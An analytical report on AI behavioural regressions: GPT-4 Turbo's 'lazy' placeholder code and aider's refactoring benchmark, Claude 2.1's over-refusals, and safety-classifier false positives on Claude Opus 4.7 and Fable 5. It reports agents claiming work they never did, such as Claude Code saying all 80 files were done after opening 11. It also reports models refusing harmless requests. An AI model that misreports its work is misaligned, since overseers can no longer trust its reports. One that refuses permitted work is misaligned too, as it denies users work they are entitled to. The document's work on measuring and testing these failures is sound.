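Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, tried to repeat the result and couldn't. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports his objection that the t-test was invalid because the lengths do not follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). He used a test without that assumption and found no significant difference. The objection to the t-test is weak, because with 477 answers in each group the averages are almost normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not. The failed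 replication matters more, but van der Watt does not give its sample size. A trial would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Lynch's, so a much smaller one could easily have missed a real effect. CIO Dive reports that other users also had trouble reproducing the result.

Even if Lynch was right, the date could not explain the complaints. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that Arawjo also pointed out that the gap was too small for users to notice. Lynch had tried only one task and measured length, and a program can be 5% shorter without missing anything. The timing is also wrong, since people were already complaining in November.

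### A benchmark for lazy coding

Paul Gauthier, the programmer who wrote aider, measured the missing work itself. Aider is a free tool that sends a model code along with a request and applies the model's edits to the user's files. If the model writes a placeholder, aider may replace working code with it.

Gauthier's existing benchmark of 133 short Python exercises was little help because, according to aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, GPT-4 Turbo was usually lazy on only two or three of them. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring (reorganizing a program without changing what it does). He therefore built a new benchmark of 89 refactoring tasks from large files in nine popular open-source projects. In each task, the model has to take one function out of a class (a bundle of related code) and make it stand alone under the same name. This is close to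 cut and paste and takes little ingenuity, but the model has to write out a long stretch of code in full.

To detect missing code, a script converts each file into an abstract syntax tree, in which every statement and expression is made up of nodes. Comments do not appear in the tree. If a function of 150 nodes comes back as a placeholder comment and an empty statement, the count drops to a handful. An answer passes if

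- the file is still valid Python;
- the function now exists outside the class;
- it has about as many nodes as before;
- the class is still there and has shrunk by about the same amount.

Gauthier concedes that this does not prove the refactoring was done correctly. He also counted the tasks in which the model added comments like "…add logic here…".

He tried two formats for the edits. In the search/replace format, the model quotes the lines to change and supplies new ones. In the unified diff format, a common standard among programmers, it marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The scores below come from his articles and aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*.

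| Version of GPT-4 | Search/replace | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (gpt-4-0613) | 26% | 59% |
| November 2023 (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 20% | 61%; 50.6% on the later leaderboard |
| January 2024 (gpt-4-0125-preview) | better than November, no figure | 33.7% |
| April 2024 (gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09) | 21.4% | 34.1% |

Only the comparison between the June and November versions bears on the original complaints, and file size complicates it. About 28% of the files were too large for the June version to read, so it could not have scored above 72%. In the search/replace format, it still completed about 23 tasks, all with smaller files, while the November version completed about 18 across all file sizes. The November version therefore did worse on the files both could read, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With unified diffs, the published totals do not show which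 version did better on those files.

These scores also measure more than laziness. In the search/replace format, the November version failed about 71 tasks but left lazy comments on only 12. Many of the other failures may have come from edits that aider could not apply. With unified diffs, the number of tasks with lazy comments fell to four, which is the basis for the article's claim of a threefold improvement. Gauthier argues that the diff format discourages the model from leaving informal notes because a strict program, not a person, normally reads a diff.

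The large improvement from a change of format suggests that GPT-4 Turbo could write the missing code but often didn't. Users had been trying their own remedies. Some told the chatbot that they had no hands, and a few insisted that this worked. Gauthier tested a prompt in which the user claimed to be blind, to have no hands and to be traumatized by truncated code, and offered a $2,000 tip. It lowered the scores in both formats. Because he combined the appeals in one prompt, any one of them might still help by itself, but the result is a good reason to distrust remedies that people have tried only a few times.

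### The repair of January 2024

On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview. It said that this version completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly than the previous one and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The announcement included no measurements, but OpenAI was in effect admitting that the November version left work unfinished.

Gauthier ran his benchmark on the new snapshot. aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the January snapshot did better than the November version with search/replace edits but worse with unified diffs, the better format for both. OpenAI's repair could therefore have helped with some edit formats and hurt with others. On the later leaderboard, the unified diff score fell from 50.6% for November to 33.7% for January, a drop of about 15 tasks out of 89, which is more than chance would usually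 produce. The November version's two scores, 61% and 50.6%, differ enough that smaller gaps may not be meaningful.

On February 4, Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). The aider results do not support that claim, but they do not refute it either, because Gauthier tested an API snapshot and Altman was writing about the app. User reports are not a better check. *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, said that people on several sites were still calling the Turbo models lazy, but its writer had already seen aider's result, so the post is not independent evidence.

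OpenAI released the next version, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, in April 2024. Gauthier called it the laziest of the Turbo models by a significant margin, although it scored level with the January model on the later leaderboard. The November version remained aider's default. GPT-4o was a clear improvement, scoring 62.9% with search/replace edits, against 21.4% for the April model. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o scored lower, at 49.4%, although it followed the edit format far more reliably than the first one had.

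### The test that would have shown it

OpenAI wrote on December 9, 2023 that it tested new models thoroughly with offline evaluations and A/B tests. Those tests evidently had not isolated this fault, because Will DePue, an OpenAI researcher, was asking users on X for examples of it. The April 2024 model's scores suggest how a test can miss such a fault. The model scored 62% on Gauthier's 133 short exercises, while the other GPT-4 models scored 63–66%, a difference he thought was probably insignificant. It showed a serious problem only on the long refactoring tasks.

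A test that could have caught this would have given long tasks to both the candidate model and the previous snapshot and measured how much of each task each one completed. It would have scored completeness separately from correctness, so that a misapplied edit did not count as a missing function. It would also have repeated each task and used the request formats that developers relied on, because the January model looked better or worse depending on the format. The same approach works outside programming. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt lists the required parts and the researchers count how many are in the answer.

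### Unfinished work in 2025 and 2026

Counting empty functions is still useful. *Decalage* (2026) reports that when small models wrote C++ programs from written requirements, 27.8% of the functions were stubs, which have the outline of a function but no working content. Most stubs were empty, but some contained comments like "in a real implementation", which GPT-4 users would have recognized. Asking the models to write secure code left the rate almost unchanged at 28.5%. These models are far smaller than those behind the main chatbots, so the rate does not apply to them.

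*LIFEBench* (2025) distinguishes two ways models avoid writing long texts. A model may decline outright, for example because the text would be too long, or it may call the full task impractical and offer an outline or summary instead. An evaluator who counts only outright refusals would miss the second.

Many newer products are agents, which work through a task in many steps, opening files and running commands by themselves. An agent can leave work unfinished by stopping too soon. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents 104 tasks, each to build a whole software project from a description, and recorded whether they declared the job finished within 100 turns. Qwen3-Thinking did so on 49.0% of tasks, GPT-5 on 13.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. GPT-5 never declared the job finished on 84.5% of tasks, so its lower figure doesn't mean it completed more of them. The 100-turn limit is also a rough measure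 of stopping too soon, because an agent that did everything in 90 turns would count as having stopped early.

Some early stops are unmistakable. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max was supposed to carry out a whole research project. Within four turns and about 65 seconds, it wrote a hypothesis, wrote that it was ready for the next instruction, and stopped without running any experiments.

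Agents can also keep working too long. *Termination Lag* (2026) examined runs in which coding agents solved their task and found that a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct solution. The agents spent most of those steps checking and exploring, but later edits sometimes broke a working solution. Training an agent to stop sooner could eliminate many of these steps, but it might also bring back unfinished work. Developers therefore need to test for completeness whenever they try to make a model more efficient.

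A model can also finish every part of a job without doing it well, and a count of missing parts would not show this. Orlanski had agents extend the same programs repeatedly and found that the agents copied and pasted code where they should have reorganized it. The programs grew into huge functions that would be hard to maintain.

In other cases the agent reports work that it has not done. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan of a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and repair. It returned a full report stating that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. That is a secondhand story about one user, but developers have acknowledged similar behavior. OpenAI said in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists failures from Anthropic's report on that model, including one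 in which it reported that it was monitoring proposed code changes when it wasn't. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with a later model, which sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

A person who asks for code in a chat window can at least see a placeholder. To catch a false report from an agent, a tester has to compare the report with a record of the agent's actions, such as which files it opened. In Russell's example, that comparison would have shown 69 files missing.

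## Refusing harmless requests: Claude 2.1 and the safety classifiers of 2026

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on November 21, 2023, the same month people began calling GPT-4 lazy. Over the following months, users and customers sent Anthropic examples of harmless requests that Claude 2.1 had refused. The model refused them partly because of an improvement that Anthropic had set out to make.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) announced that the model made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. To measure this, the company asked hard factual questions and counted wrong answers, such as naming Montero as the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, separately from admissions of uncertainty. Claude 2.1 was "significantly more likely to demur" than its predecessor.

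A model can halve its false statements with or without giving fewer correct answers. Suppose an old version gets 40 of 100 hard questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 20. If the new version declines 20 more, all of which the old one got wrong, users lose no correct answers. But if it gets 30 right and 20 wrong and declines 50, its false statements still halve, and users lose ten correct answers.

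*The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic's report on its next generation of models, acknowledges that a model that often says it doesn't know makes fewer mistakes but also declines some borderline questions it would have got right. The company tracked right, wrong and unsure answers separately, and it kept about 60 easier questions to check that a model was not declining too many. All its models answered nearly all of these correctly, so Claude 2.1 probably wasn't reluctant to answer questions about well-known facts.

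A model can also over-refuse by declining a harmless request that it could fulfil because it takes the request to be harmful. People seem to mind this more than an admission of ignorance or inability. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that ethical refusals won significantly fewer votes than technical ones. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. Claude 2.1 refused too often on both ethical and technical grounds, and the two faults need different tests.

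### A sentence out of place

Claude 2.1 could take in 200,000 tokens at once, or about 500 pages. Gregory Kamradt tested whether it could find a single sentence in that much text. He took Paul Graham's essays about startups and inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco was, and Claude 2.1 often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer.

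The model scored 27% on this test. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (December 6, 2023) reports that adding one sentence raised the score to 98%. Anthropic began Claude's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the model had to continue from there. The model could evidently find the sentence about Dolores Park all along, so the low score reflected its behavior rather than its capability.

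Anthropic attributed the reluctance to Claude 2.1's training on data meant to reduce inaccuracies, which included examples of not answering when a document gives too little support for an answer. The company believes this made the model less likely to rely on a sentence that looks out of place. It reproduced the effect by adding a line declaring May 23 "National Needle Hunting Day" to a US appropriations bill. Claude detected the line but was reluctant to treat the holiday as real. When Anthropic asked about a sentence that belonged in Graham's essays, the model answered correctly wherever the sentence appeared.

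That last comparison supports the explanation, but it covers only one sentence. Anthropic also wrote that the added words improved answers about sentences that did belong in the document, and reported a score of 90–95% with those words. This is hard to reconcile with a model that already answered such a question correctly wherever the sentence appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* cautioned that the trick might work only in the tested scenario.

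The useful reply would quote the stray sentence and add that it seems out of place. Some caution is reasonable, since a holiday in the middle of a spending bill could be a mistake or a joke, but a lawyer searching a long contract for an unusual clause is looking for the sentence that doesn't fit.

Anthropic wrote that its own tests had not captured this "increased reluctance". The tests used real tasks on real documents, where the answer normally fits the surrounding text. On those tasks, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2.0 and was three to four times less likely to wrongly claim that a document supported a statement. The word "increased" implies a change from Claude 2.0, but the 27% and the 98% are both scores for Claude 2.1, so they don't measure how much the update contributed.

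For Claude 3, Anthropic made the test harder to pass by luck. It used 30 different pairs of hidden sentence and question, and added a second collection of documents to Graham's essays. It also added the helpful opening words to every prompt, because they reduced refusals. These changes made the test a good measure of whether a model could find a sentence, but the opening words would have hidden any remaining reluctance to answer.

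### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

One of Anthropic's examples of over-refusal is a request to outline a science fiction novel. Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds, while Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the next generation, wrote the outline.

A single example could be chance, so Anthropic also reported results on XSTest, a published set of about 200 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A prompt of this kind might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Claude 2.1 refused 35.1% of the prompts and Claude 3 Opus refused 9%, or about 70 refusals compared with 18. That difference is much too large to be chance.

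XSTest exaggerates how often an ordinary user would be refused, because its harmless prompts are all written to look harmful. Anthropic also tested its models on more typical requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, which it split into toxic and non-toxic requests. A good model should refuse many of the toxic requests and few of the others, so a developer cannot improve the result just by making the model refuse more or less often overall. On this test too, the Claude 3 models refused harmless prompts much less often than the Claude 2 models.

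Anthropic also used complaints from customers and users to build a test set of harmless prompts that Claude 2.1 had tended to refuse. Such a set is useful for checking a fix, but it is a poor way to compare versions because the prompts were chosen because Claude 2.1 tended to refuse them. A model that refused harmless prompts just as often, but different ones, would score better.

Anthropic counted refusals by having another model grade the replies and by searching the text for phrases typical of a refusal. A phrase search can miss a refusal that politely changes the subject, or count a helpful answer that begins with an apology, so it makes sense to use both methods.

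These results show that Claude 2.1 was worse than its successor. To count as a regression, it must also have been worse than Claude 2.0, and the evidence for that is weak. Anthropic wrote in its discussion of XSTest that Opus improved on Claude 2 as well, which suggests that the whole generation had the fault. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes the model as built on the same base as Claude 2 and similar to it in most respects other than honesty and long documents. Claude 2.1 may have inherited its over-refusals, and people may have complained about it simply because it was the model they were using.

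Anthropic could have tested for this before the release, because researchers had already published XSTest. The appendix reports only tests of honesty and of long documents. Running XSTest on Claude 2.1 would presumably have shown a refusal rate of about 35%, a reason to investigate further. Running it on Claude 2.0 as well would have shown whether the update had caused this. With about 200 prompts, a gap of ten percentage points between the versions would be hard to attribute to chance.

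XSTest would not have revealed the problem with the Dolores Park sentence, which was about a sandwich and didn't sound dangerous. Its harmless prompts also would not have shown whether the model was refusing what it should, because a model that helped with everything would get a perfect score on them. Google's Gemini refused some harmless image prompts in early 2024, so over-refusal was not unique to Anthropic.

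### Refusals that come from outside the model

By 2026, Anthropic was also using safety classifiers to block requests, so a user could get a refusal even when the model would have answered. Retraining the model would not fix those refusals.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Its safeguards automatically blocked requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity uses. Anthropic said it wanted to try the safeguards first on a model weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public partly because of its hacking skills. Security professionals with legitimate reasons to attack a system, such as testing a client's defenses, could apply for an exemption.

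Programmers were soon reporting blocks on work that had nothing to do with hacking. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, summarizing an article in The Register, counts more than 30 reports in April on GitHub, where Anthropic tracks bugs in its coding tool, Claude Code. In one, Claude refused to process prompts in Russian. Others concerned cybersecurity course material and research on the structure of biological molecules. Some users with an approved exemption found that the exemption had no effect on the classifier when they used the API.

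Thirty reports show that the fault existed but not how common it was, because nobody knows how many similar requests went through, and most people whose requests are blocked don't report it. The number of reports had also been rising since October 2025, and Opus 4.7 was available for only the second half of April, so the new classifier cannot account for all of the increase.

Better evidence comes from people who did the same work on both versions. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, one user reported working on an internal software project with Opus 4.6 for a few weeks without trouble, then getting an error message about Anthropic's usage policy on every action with Opus 4.7. In another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the filters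 were noticeably stricter than those of 4.6 and that there were "a lot of false positives on legit code", meaning harmless requests that the classifier flagged. This is still anecdotal, but Cursor handles requests from many customers and could see that the problem affected more than one of them.

Anthropic had aimed the safeguards at high-risk hacking, so the update was a behavioral regression for that user, unless the project contained something risky that the user did not mention.

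### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

A filter can be right about nearly every request and still block mostly harmless ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks every harmful request but also 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block all 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 20 harmless requests for each harmful one.

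In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the filter flags a share *c* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

harmless blocks per harmful request caught = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*c* × *p*).

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the same filter blocks about 200 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. A classifier for bioweapons will therefore tend to have a worse ratio than an equally well-made classifier for a common offense. Almost any filter used on millions of requests can be expected to produce absurd blocks like those reported on GitHub.

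A company can choose how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and the last few harmful requests are the hardest to catch without blocking many harmless ones. Suppose a new threshold raises the share of harmful requests caught from 90% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.5% to 2%. Out of the same 100,000 requests, the filter now catches nine more harmful ones and blocks about 1,500 more harmless ones, or about 167 for each additional catch.

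Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could do. A programmer who has to rephrase a question loses a few minutes, while one successful request for help with a dangerous virus could contribute to many deaths. Someone can consistently think that 167 mistaken blocks are too many to stop one more piece of spam but acceptable to stop a biological weapon.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

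Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. Only a small group of vetted organizations could use Mythos 5. In Fable 5, classifiers check every request. If one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the user gets a notice.

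Complaints began within a day. In *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a report for The Register, Claburn (2026) describes what happened to Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Essentially every Claude Code session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". An immunologist found that the word "cancer" triggered the biology classifier. Another user could not get help with a security architect's résumé.

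Something else the software sent with Famulare's greeting, or something about the account, may have set off the classifier. The greeting itself is an unlikely cause, because everyone who typed it would have had the same result, and he reported that the session contained no files or tool results. A developer who tested only the text that users type would miss a cause of either kind.

According to it-daily's *False Positives*, words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" in a programmer's prompt or project files could trigger a fallback or a block, and people working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most. In Rust, "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword for code in which the programmer takes over some of the safety checks, so a classifier that reacts to the word will flag a lot of routine code.

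Anthropic had warned at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the block was justified, so it is not a false positive rate. It also counts sessions rather than requests, and a session can contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests and each has a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of sessions (1 − 0.9975^20) will have at least one fallback. So 5% of sessions could mean only 1 request in 400.

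An average also hides how unevenly fallbacks affect users. A person who uses the chatbot to plan meals might never see one, while a biologist could see one in every session. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, gives a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench, so anyone who ran it on the new model was measuring the older one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the version on the newsletter's own site, adds that testing without the classifiers would not help much, since the public cannot use the model that way. A score measured with the classifiers on can also go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts one.

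Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin and wrote that it had made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It later published a detailed list of cybersecurity uses, which helps to distinguish deliberate blocks from mistaken ones.

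| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk, with legitimate uses | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk, with some potential for misuse | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
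| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, security courses | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

By this list, the classifiers are meant to refuse a penetration tester but not someone who wants to remove unused lines of code. The low-risk row is less clear, because Anthropic knowingly blocks many requests there that it would prefer to allow. In biology, the policy at launch was much broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The block on "cancer" was an over-refusal because the request was harmless, but it was more or less what Anthropic had expected.

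Most of Fable 5's refusals are not behavioral regressions, because Anthropic foresaw that the classifiers would block many harmless requests and decided that this was worth it. Users also missed out on an improvement more than they lost something they had, since a blocked request usually got an answer from Opus 4.8, the model they would have been using the week before. A block in Opus 4.7 could leave the user with an error message. An unexplained fallback on "hello!" is different, because no stated policy covers it.

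Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic cited the many complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign of their strength. That is a poor argument, because a classifier that blocked requests at random would also attract complaints but would stop very little misuse. The company also cited thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards, which are much better evidence.

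### Limits without a notice

Anthropic treated requests differently if they involved work to develop the most advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, gives building the infrastructure to train large models as an example. When Fable 5's safeguards detected such a request, the model still answered, but less well than it could have, and the user was not notified. A paragraph in the 319-page system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety, described these limits.

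According to the system card, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its answers in some direction), or add a small set of weights trained for the purpose. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The limits affected 0.03% of all requests, but an AI researcher's chance of getting a weakened answer could have been much higher. If the affected organizations made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because companies that develop AI probably send far more traffic than average.

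The reaction was fierce, even among people who usually sympathize with Anthropic's concern for safety. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote of "secret sabotage". Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limits visible.

In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic gave technical reasons for hiding the safeguards. It argued that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce "very few false positives". The company now considered hiding them the wrong trade-off. In another part of the statement, ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, warned that making the safeguards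 visible would temporarily increase false positives.

The argument about probing is sound, but outsiders could not check the claim about false positives. People report a mistaken block when they see one. If a student had asked about training a small model and received a deliberately poor answer, the student would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the subject, so complaints would have been few whether or not the safeguard was accurate.

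The hidden limits were intentional, so they were not a regression either, but they would have looked like one. Anyone who compared Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 on this kind of work might have recorded a loss of ability. Counting refusals would not have revealed the limits, because the model had not refused.

### What the reductions measured

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone on June 12 and restored it on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier, which stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic announced that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, two of the uses the company least wanted to block. This made the same model harder to use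 for that work.

Anthropic improved its biology classifier in August. The classifier learns what to block from a set of written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, fallbacks related to biology dropped by about 85%, mainly for health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still fell back to an Opus model.

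Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported this figure and the 85% for biology, both of which come from Anthropic, and noted that the interventions had been a major complaint among developers.

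Neither measures accuracy alone. Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, which the classifiers often used to treat as a reason to intervene, and Anthropic says this accounts for part of the 60%. Suppose 30 out of 100 interventions had concerned vulnerability searches, and all 30 stopped because Anthropic now allows those searches. If the total fell to 40, that would be a 60% reduction, but the other 70 interventions would have fallen only to 40, a 43% reduction.

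Much of the 85% reduction in biology must have the same explanation, since Anthropic had at first blocked almost everything in the field. Readers also can't work out from a percentage reduction alone how many mistaken blocks remain. An 85% cut could mean that the share of harmless biology questions flagged fell from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%.

Anthropic wrote that it had checked that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with potential for misuse, but it gave no figure for how many harmful requests are still caught. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or only more lenient.

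### Testing in pairs

A paired test measures both whether a system blocks harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. For each harmful request, the tester writes a harmless one with similar vocabulary and subject matter. In one pair, a programmer might ask why an "unsafe" block in Rust crashes, and an attacker might ask for help using such a crash to take over someone else's server. The system passes only if it answers the programmer and blocks the attacker's request.

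Scoring by pairs removes the easy ways to do well. A filter that blocks everything or allows everything passes no pairs. Neither does one that reacts only to the word "unsafe", because it treats both requests in a pair alike. A filter that decides each request by coin toss would pass only a quarter of the pairs.

To look for a regression, the tester runs the same pairs on the old and new versions and sorts the changes. If the new version blocks an attacker that the old one helped and still answers the programmer, it has improved. If it now blocks the programmer and treats the attacker as before, it has regressed with no gain in safety. In some pairs, the old version will have helped both people and the new one will block both, and somebody has to decide whether stopping the attacker justifies refusing the programmer. Anthropic's table of intended treatment would be useful because the tester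 has to know in advance which requests the company means to block.

The test should go through the whole product and record whether the model or a classifier produced each refusal. Testers who send prompts straight to the model will miss the blocks that people met on Opus 4.7. They also need to grade the quality of the answers, or they would miss a limit like the hidden one on Fable 5.

Testing only harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would not have caught the fallback on "hello!", which resembles nothing harmful. Testers also need everyday requests sent from different kinds of account, and they need many of them because wrongful blocks are rare. If a filter blocks none of *n* randomly chosen harmless requests, its true rate of wrongful blocks is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show at that confidence level that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000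 requests with no blocks. An automatic test can easily do this before every release.

Pairs can also test for the other kind of refusal, in which a model is too quick to say it doesn't know. A tester can give the model a long document that contains the answer to a question, and a copy with the answer removed. The model should answer from the first and admit that it can't from the second. Some of the answers should be in sentences that look out of place, and the tester should leave out the helpful opening words.

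## Corrective instructions that overshot: Gemini's images in 2024 and Grok's prompt in 2025

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini refused some harmless requests for pictures of people. It also drew the Founding Fathers of the United States as people of color, which got far more attention. Google had been trying to correct a real weakness of image generators, but the correction also affected pictures where it didn't belong. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in a similar way after changes to its system prompt.

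### The weakness Google wanted to correct

When a request for a picture of a doctor doesn't specify the doctor's sex or race, an image generator tends to choose whatever was common in its training pictures. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which generators drew CEOs as men and assistants as women, or attractive people as white and poor people as people of color.

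A common remedy, which researchers call a diversity intervention, is to add a few words to the request asking for people of different races or sexes. This avoids retraining the model, but it adds the same words to every request, whatever the picture is meant to show.

Google's stated aim was more careful than that. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture, he wrote. Gemini failed by this standard, and Google did not dispute that the pictures were wrong.

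### From launch to pause in three weeks

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot at the beginning of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model, and renamed the chatbot Gemini a few days later. Users began noticing problems shortly after the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

Examples of Gemini's images spread widely on Wednesday, February 21. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduces a post by a user who had asked for the Founding Fathers and found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. Another user had made a game of trying to get a picture of a white man and had not yet succeeded. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Gemini also produced images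 of women or people of color when users asked for Vikings, Nazis and the Pope.

Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests but that "historical contexts have more nuance to them". On February 22, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Raghavan published his explanation the next day. He wrote that Google's tuning to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

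Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff on February 27 that the responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024, with a new model, Imagen 3. It offered the feature first to paying subscribers, in English, according to its *New in Gemini*, which credited improved sets of test prompts and red-teaming but gave no results. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that free users got the feature later.

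The episode is a behavioral regression only in a loose sense, since Gemini had not drawn people before February. The model's growing caution is closer to a regression, because "over time" implies that it had once been less cautious. But Raghavan did not say whether the model changed before or after the launch.

### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

Google confirmed that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and that the tuning lacked necessary exceptions, but it did not explain how the tuning worked. Outsiders inferred that Gemini added words about diversity to users' requests before passing them to Imagen 2. Wan and colleagues, for example, attribute the complaints about historical figures to added instructions.

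Raghavan wrote only that Google had "tuned" the feature. The word often means further training of a model's weights, and NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public (2024), described the fault as a "fine-tuning" error. But "tuning" can also refer to changing a prompt, so his wording doesn't rule out a rewritten request.

The Founding Fathers example fits both explanations. If Gemini added a phrase about diversity to every request, it would still have been there when the user asked for more accuracy. If the tendency was in the model's weights, asking for accuracy might not have overcome it. We would need a record of the text that reached Imagen 2 to know which explanation is right.

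The six months without images of people are only weak evidence that the problem went deeper than an added phrase, which would have been easy to delete. Google was also replacing the image model and had good reason to be careful after such a public failure.

### Bias or a badly scoped rule

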